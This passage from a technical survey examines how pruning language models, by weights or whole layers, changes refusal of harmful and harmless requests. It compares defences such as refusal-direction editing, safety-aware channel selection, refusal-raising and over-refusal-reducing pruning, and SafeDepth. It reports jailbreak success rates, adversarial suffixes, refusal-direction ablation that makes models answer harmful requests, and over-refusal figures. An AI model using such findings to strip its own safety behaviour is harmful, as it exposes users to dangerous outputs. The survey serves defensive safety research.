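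NVIDIA calls the result "the aligned and pruned reasoning model", and its model card describes it as ready for commercial use. The card's results table shows that the model is good at maths, and also covers science, coding, tool use, instruction following, long documents and a broad exam of expert knowledge. It has no refusal test, so a company choosing a chat model from this table couldn't tell whether the pruned model still refuses harmful requests. The table also compares the model with Qwen3-8B but not with the aligned model before pruning. Two releases from one developer are too few to show how common these omissions are.

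### From thinner layers to missing ones

Weight pruning leaves every layer in place. Even with half its weights at zero, a layer still computes a rough version of its usual update and passes it to the layer trained to follow it. Depth pruning removes the update entirely. Deleting even one layer can significantly degrade the model, though Shrestha and colleagues found that some early layers in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama made little difference. Scores after removing half the weights therefore can't predict scores after removing half the layers. Tropeano and colleagues likewise warn that their results from removing whole attention layers may not apply to weight pruning.

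Weight pruning can also be more selective than layer removal, because it can remove individual weights. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) uses this to make a model safer, and reports a rise in refusals from 55.7% to 93.2% on one test. Rath and Maliakkal suspect that the same selectivity makes Wanda harmful to safety, because it keeps the weights most active on ordinary text and may discard those that produce the caution a model learned in training. They doubt that methods which remove whole structures can fail in the same way, but leave the question open. Layer removal could still have a coarser version of the problem, since Block Influence ranks layers by what they do on a sample of text.

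The importance of that sample probably does carry over. When von Rad and colleagues chose weights using maths and science questions instead of web text, the pruned LLaMA's GSM8K score rose from 37% to 55%. Adding harmful requests to the sample might similarly protect refusal, but it would not be enough on its own. Dhoka and colleagues ranked layers on a sample that included some harmful requests, and their models still lost about a third to 70% of the refusal gap.

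A comparison modelled on the Minitron pair could separate the effect of removing layers from that of compression in general. A developer could start from an aligned model, make one version shallower and another narrower, and retrain both in the same way. Testing all three on harmful and harmless requests would show whether the gap in refusal rates between the two kinds of request shrinks more in the shallower version than in the narrower one.

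## Compression methods designed to keep or restore refusal

The simplest way to account for refusal when pruning is to add harmful requests to the sample text. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested this by using Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They made two pruned versions of each model, one using ordinary instructions as the sample text and the other using harmful requests together with Llama-2's refusals. They also pruned Llama-2 by magnitude and quantised both models.

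The table shows attack success on AdvBench requests, where any reply without a stock refusal phrase counts as a success. The last column gives the cosine similarity between each pruned model's refusal direction and the intact model's.

| Model | Plain requests | Requests with an adversarial suffix | Similarity of refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, intact | 16% | 9% | |
| Wanda, sample of refusals | 17% | 13% | 0.35 |
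| Wanda, ordinary sample | 17% | 24% | 0.54 |
| Magnitude | 60% | 35% | 0.34 |
| Llama-3, intact | 1% | 1% | |
| Wanda, sample of refusals | 1% | 4% | 0.73 |
| Wanda, ordinary sample | 4% | 13% | 0.90 |

The sample of refusals made both models more resistant to suffixes, and their average scores on five ability tests were less than 2 points lower than with the ordinary sample. But both the sample and the test requests came from AdvBench, so the benefit could be smaller on other requests. The plain requests lacked the usual chat formatting, which probably explains why even the intact Llama-2 failed to refuse 16% of them.

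### Does the refusal direction explain the loss?

In every compressed model, a single direction still controlled refusal. Removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Quantisation hardly changed this direction (its similarity to the original was at least 0.99), while pruning often changed it a lot. Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this is why pruned models lose more safety than quantised ones.

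Their results only partly support this. Magnitude pruning changed the direction most and did the most damage. But with Wanda, the sample of refusals changed the direction more than the ordinary sample in both models, yet did less damage. The similarities are also hard to compare because each direction comes from the layer and token position where it works best, and that place changed in four of the five pruned models. Directions taken from different places in the intact model would also differ.

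*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit quantisation moved the internal state along the refusal direction with the predicted sign. But in the altered version whose behaviour changed most, the state moved the opposite way. The state also moved about as far in a setting where behaviour did not change.

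### Strengthening refusal in one layer

The repair that Chhabra and Khalili propose, Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD), changes the weights of a single layer in the pruned model:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W$$

Here $W$ is a matrix that writes the attention or MLP output into the running vector, $r$ is the intact model's refusal direction, and $\alpha$ is 0.02 for attention and 0.01 for the MLP. The change multiplies the part of the layer's output along $r$ by $1 + \alpha\lVert r\rVert^2$. For the MLP, this part grows by 1% if $r$ has a length of 1 and doubles if $r$ has a length of 10. The paper doesn't specify the length, though its notation suggests that $r$ is not rescaled to 1.

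AIRD reduced attack success by up to 41%. For Llama-2 pruned with the ordinary sample, the success rate of attacks with suffixes fell from 24% to about 14%, still above the intact model's 9%. After magnitude pruning, the success rate of plain requests fell from 60% to about 48%, three times the intact model's rate. Scores on the ability tests changed by at most 2 points. Chhabra and Khalili also report an 18.4% reduction from a rate of 1%, but that rate is a single success in 100 prompts, which cannot fall by 18.4%.

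The main results include no test of over-refusal after the repair. This omission is important because AIRD amplifies whatever the layer writes along $r$ on every prompt, including harmless prompts that already push the model towards refusing. A repair along one direction may also miss some kinds of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a safety-related direction from three models, and they still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that they should have refused for reasons other than safety.

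Another option is to restore some of the deleted weights, as *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) does in pruned vision-language models. The method switches off attention heads one at a time to find those that most affect the response to malicious instructions. Within those heads, it restores the pruned neurons that matter for safety and are also useful for ordinary tasks.

### Protecting channels at run time

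Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, try to avoid the damage in the first place. Their method, Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning, keeps all the weights in storage and chooses at run time which channels to use. A channel is one of the inputs to a weight matrix. The method works as follows:

1. Record in advance how active each channel is on ordinary web text, on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts.
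2. When new prompts arrive, pick out a few important tokens and run only those a few layers ahead. This is the probe.
3. Compare the probe's channel activity with the stored activity for harmless and harmful prompts.
4. If it is closer to the harmful pattern, reserve places for the channels that were most active on harmful prompts. Fill the other places with the channels that score highest on general importance.
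5. Run the full prompts through the chosen channels.

For example, pruning 30% of a matrix's 1,000 channels leaves 700. When a prompt looks harmful, the method reserves 300 of those 700 places and fills the other 400 by the usual score. The comparison in step 3 uses the KL divergence. The condition printed in the paper would reserve places when a prompt looks harmless, which is the opposite of what the text describes, so it probably contains a sign error.

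This is a crude way to find the channels that refusal depends on, because it ranks them by activity on harmful prompts alone. Channels that are active on every prompt can therefore take many of the reserved places. Protecting components that seem critical may not always help either. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identified 30 components that seemed critical for refusal. With half its weights pruned, the model refused 32.5% of harmful requests when those components were removed and 32.6% when random ones were removed.

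The method's reported 50% improvement is relative to plain Probe Pruning, which it builds on, not to the intact model. With 30% of the channels pruned, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 57% of the test prompts with the protection and 38% without it, a difference of 19 percentage points. With random pruning, it refused 32%. The 50% gain was the largest among the three models tested. The other gains, 37% and 13%, appear to be for Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B.

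Patel and colleagues do not report over-refusal separately, but they measure how accurately the pruned models decide which prompts to refuse, as a percentage of the intact model's accuracy. The protection raised this score from 62% to 74% in Llama-2 and from 82% to 86% in Qwen, so the extra refusals were not indiscriminate. (The paper's text gives a lower baseline for Llama-2, 57.5%.) They did not test maths or knowledge, so the effect on ability is unknown. The method prunes only parts of the middle layers and leaves the first six and last three layers intact, so every layer still runs.

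### Removing weights to raise or lower refusal

Ordinary pruning removes the weights that seem least important. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* instead removes weights that contribute to harmful answers. It first collects the model's own replies to many prompts, sorts them into safe and unsafe with Llama Guard 4 and a list of refusal phrases, and keeps a small, varied set of each. It then computes Wanda scores on the replies alone, leaving out the prompts, and divides one score by the other:

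$$I = \frac{S_{\text{unsafe}}}{S_{\text{safe}} + \epsilon}$$

A weight that scores 6 on unsafe replies and 2 on safe ones has a ratio of about 3. The method finds the matrix where high ratios are most concentrated, sets 10% of its weights to zero and recalculates the ratios, repeating this until at least 3% of the model's parameters have been set to zero. The version in the table below tries several sequences of cuts in parallel and keeps the most promising. Another model scores utility out of 10.

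| Model | Unsafe answers, before and after | Harmless prompts refused, before and after | Utility, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8%, 1.2% | 22.7%, 46.0% | 8.07, 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2%, 4.3% | 17.7%, 25.3% | 8.78, 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8%, 3.8% | 16.3%, 24.3% | 8.90, 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0%, 0.7% | 40.2%, 43.0% | 7.40, 6.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7%, 1.0% | 42.5%, 65.0% | 7.35, 6.48 |
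| Llama-3-8B, weakened by fine-tuning | 20.2%, 3.7% | 43.0%, 24.3% | 8.61, 7.13 |

Refusals on HarmBench rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, apparently for Mistral-7B. Over-refusal in the same model doubled to nearly half of harmless prompts, so the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts grew only from about 33 to 47 points. These gap figures are rough because the harmless prompts come from a different benchmark, JailbreakBench, but they suggest that the model became better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Over-refusal rose in every model except the Llama model, whose earlier fine-tuning had weakened its safety training.

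Pruning hardly changed how well the model predicted the text of harmful prompts, which suggests that the model still understood them. Pruning mainly made the first words of a harmful answer less likely and the first words of a refusal more likely.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProSafePrune*, use pruning for the opposite purpose. Their method, projected safety pruning, is meant to stop models refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. They record each weight matrix's outputs on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 200 that only sound harmful, and find the 16 main directions for each group. They then compute

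$$\Omega = (I - \Pi_{\text{ordinary}})\,\Pi_{\text{harmful}}\,\Pi_{\text{sounds harmful}}, \qquad W' = (I - \lambda\Omega)W$$

where each $\Pi$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along one group's directions. Read from right to left, $\Omega$ takes the part of the output typical of alarming but harmless requests, keeps what it shares with harmful requests, and discards what it shares with ordinary ones. The method removes most or all of the remainder from a few middle layers, chosen because they separate the three groups well. In Llama-2-7B these are layers 13 to 16.

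| Model | OR-Bench (harmless), refused | XSTest (harmless), refused | AdvBench (harmful), refused | JailbreakBench (harmful), refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, intact | 89% | 34% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B, pruned | 27% | 11% | 98.5% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B, intact | 67% | 5% | 99% | 95% |
| Llama-3-8B, pruned | 29% | 1% | 96.5% | 93% |

Over-refusal fell sharply, while the models kept nearly all their refusals of harmful requests. XSTest is the fairer test, because OR-Bench also supplied the examples of requests that only sound harmful. But the selection has to be precise, because Llama-2's refusals fell to 79.5% on AdvBench and 71% on JailbreakBench when Chen and colleagues left out $\Pi_{\text{sounds harmful}}$ and so removed harmful directions more broadly.

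Pruning can therefore increase or decrease refusal, depending on which weights are removed. Like the layer-editing defence of Zhao and colleagues, both methods change behaviour but keep every layer, and neither noticeably reduces the resources needed to run the model. A substantial reduction requires removing far more of the model, which causes general damage that careful selection may not prevent.

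### Skipping layers with safety feedback

*Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) prunes what it calls "layers", but these are the small matrices that fine-tuning added to each layer, and the original layers remain. The closest published method to safety-aware depth pruning appears to be *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026), which considers safety when choosing which layers to skip at run time but doesn't delete any.

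Li and Harris first examined FlexiDepth, an existing method that lets each token skip some of the last 16 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. FlexiDepth raised the rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, from 8% to 42%. When they restored the skipped layers only while the model read the prompt, the rate fell to 10%. Restoring them only while it wrote the answer left the rate at 36%. However, restoring the layers only for the prompt also raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 12% to 28%. Restoring them in both phases lowered these refusals to 7%.

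Restoring only layer 18 or only layer 20 during prompt reading reduced unsafe answers from 50% to 22%, while restoring only layer 32 made no difference. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 32 prompts, so the exact ranking of layers is uncertain. A probe could detect harmful intent well at layer 16 (AUC 0.946), so layers 18 and 20 probably help turn recognition of harm into refusal. Both are deeper than the safety layers reported for this model (6 to 12), and depth pruning often removes layers at this depth.

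SafeDepth adds two small trained parts to the frozen model. An adapter estimates a skipped layer's update using little computation, and a router decides for each token whether to run or skip each layer. The router first learns to save computation while matching the full model's predictions. Li and Harris then take harmful requests that the model answered unsafely, switch one layer on or off for the whole prompt, and generate a new answer. If the answer becomes safe, they repeat the test one token at a time to find which decisions mattered, and train the router to prefer those. They include harmless requests to prevent new over-refusals.

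| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WildJailbreak, unsafe answers | HarmBench human jailbreaks, unsafe answers | Safe XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth | 8% | 9% | 4% | 70% |
| FlexiDepth | 42% | 55% | 12% | 66% |
| SafeDepth without safety feedback | 47% | not reported | 15% | 68% |
| SafeDepth | 30% | 25% | 4% | 67% |
| Eight layers deleted by Block Influence | 60% | 87% | 77% | 2% |

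Comparing SafeDepth with and without the feedback gives the clearest evidence that safety can guide the choice of layers. The feedback reduced both unsafe answers and over-refusal, but it lowered the GSM8K score by about one point and increased computation by 5%. SafeDepth still gave more than three times as many unsafe answers on WildJailbreak as the full model, and its MMLU score fell from 67% to 59%. It used 30% less computation than the full model on GSM8K but 35% more on WildJailbreak, where its answers were twice as long, probably because it refused less often.

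The last row gives the results for a model from which Li and Harris simply deleted a quarter of the layers. On WildJailbreak, 98% of this model's answers got stuck in repetitive loops, so its high rates of unsafe answers and refusals are unreliable.

### What a depth version would need

No published method appears to delete whole layers using a score that includes refusal. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) describes depth-pruning methods that rank layers by similarity, perplexity or changes in the model's output scores. *Forward-Free LLM Depth Pruning via Weight Redundancy* (2026) uses the weights alone and never runs a prompt. *Prompt-based Depth Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) states the usual goal formally as choosing a set $b$ of $k$ layers whose removal leaves the smallest expected loss $L(b)$. One could add refusal to this goal with two penalties:

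$$\min_{|b|=k}\; L(b) + \beta\,\max(0,\, H_0 - H(b)) + \gamma\,\max(0,\, B(b) - B_0)$$

Here $H$ is the refusal rate on harmful prompts, $B$ is the refusal rate on harmless prompts, and $H_0$ and $B_0$ are the same rates for the intact model. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each kind of change matters.

Suppose a hypothetical model refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, and both weights are 1. The first cut gives a loss of 2.40 and reduces refusals of harmful prompts to 60%, for a total of 2.40 + 0.35 = 2.75. A second cut gives a loss of 2.45, with refusal rates of 90% and 8%, for a total of 2.45 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 2.53. The first cut is better under the usual goal, but the second is better under the extended one. A third cut that makes the model refuse nearly everything would incur a large penalty through $B$. Broken text would have to count as a failure on both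 kinds of prompt, or a model that wrote nonsense could avoid part of the penalty.

There are more than 10 million ways to remove 8 of 32 layers, too many to test. Removing one layer at a time, and choosing the best candidate at each step, would require only 228 tests. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per test, the model would write 45,600 short answers. That is feasible for a small model, but the search could miss layers that matter only in combination. A fixed cut is also less flexible than SafeDepth, which can run layer 20 for one token and skip it for the next. Training at random depths, which Azizi and colleagues used for loops, might make a model more tolerant of such cuts, though that would need testing.

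The experimenter would then have to measure refusal again after healing, because healing changed refusal a great deal in Dhoka and colleagues' experiments. The cut that looks safest before healing may not be the safest afterwards. This second measurement needs new prompts of both kinds, because a model selected and healed on one set of prompts could do well on that set and still answer other types of harmful request.
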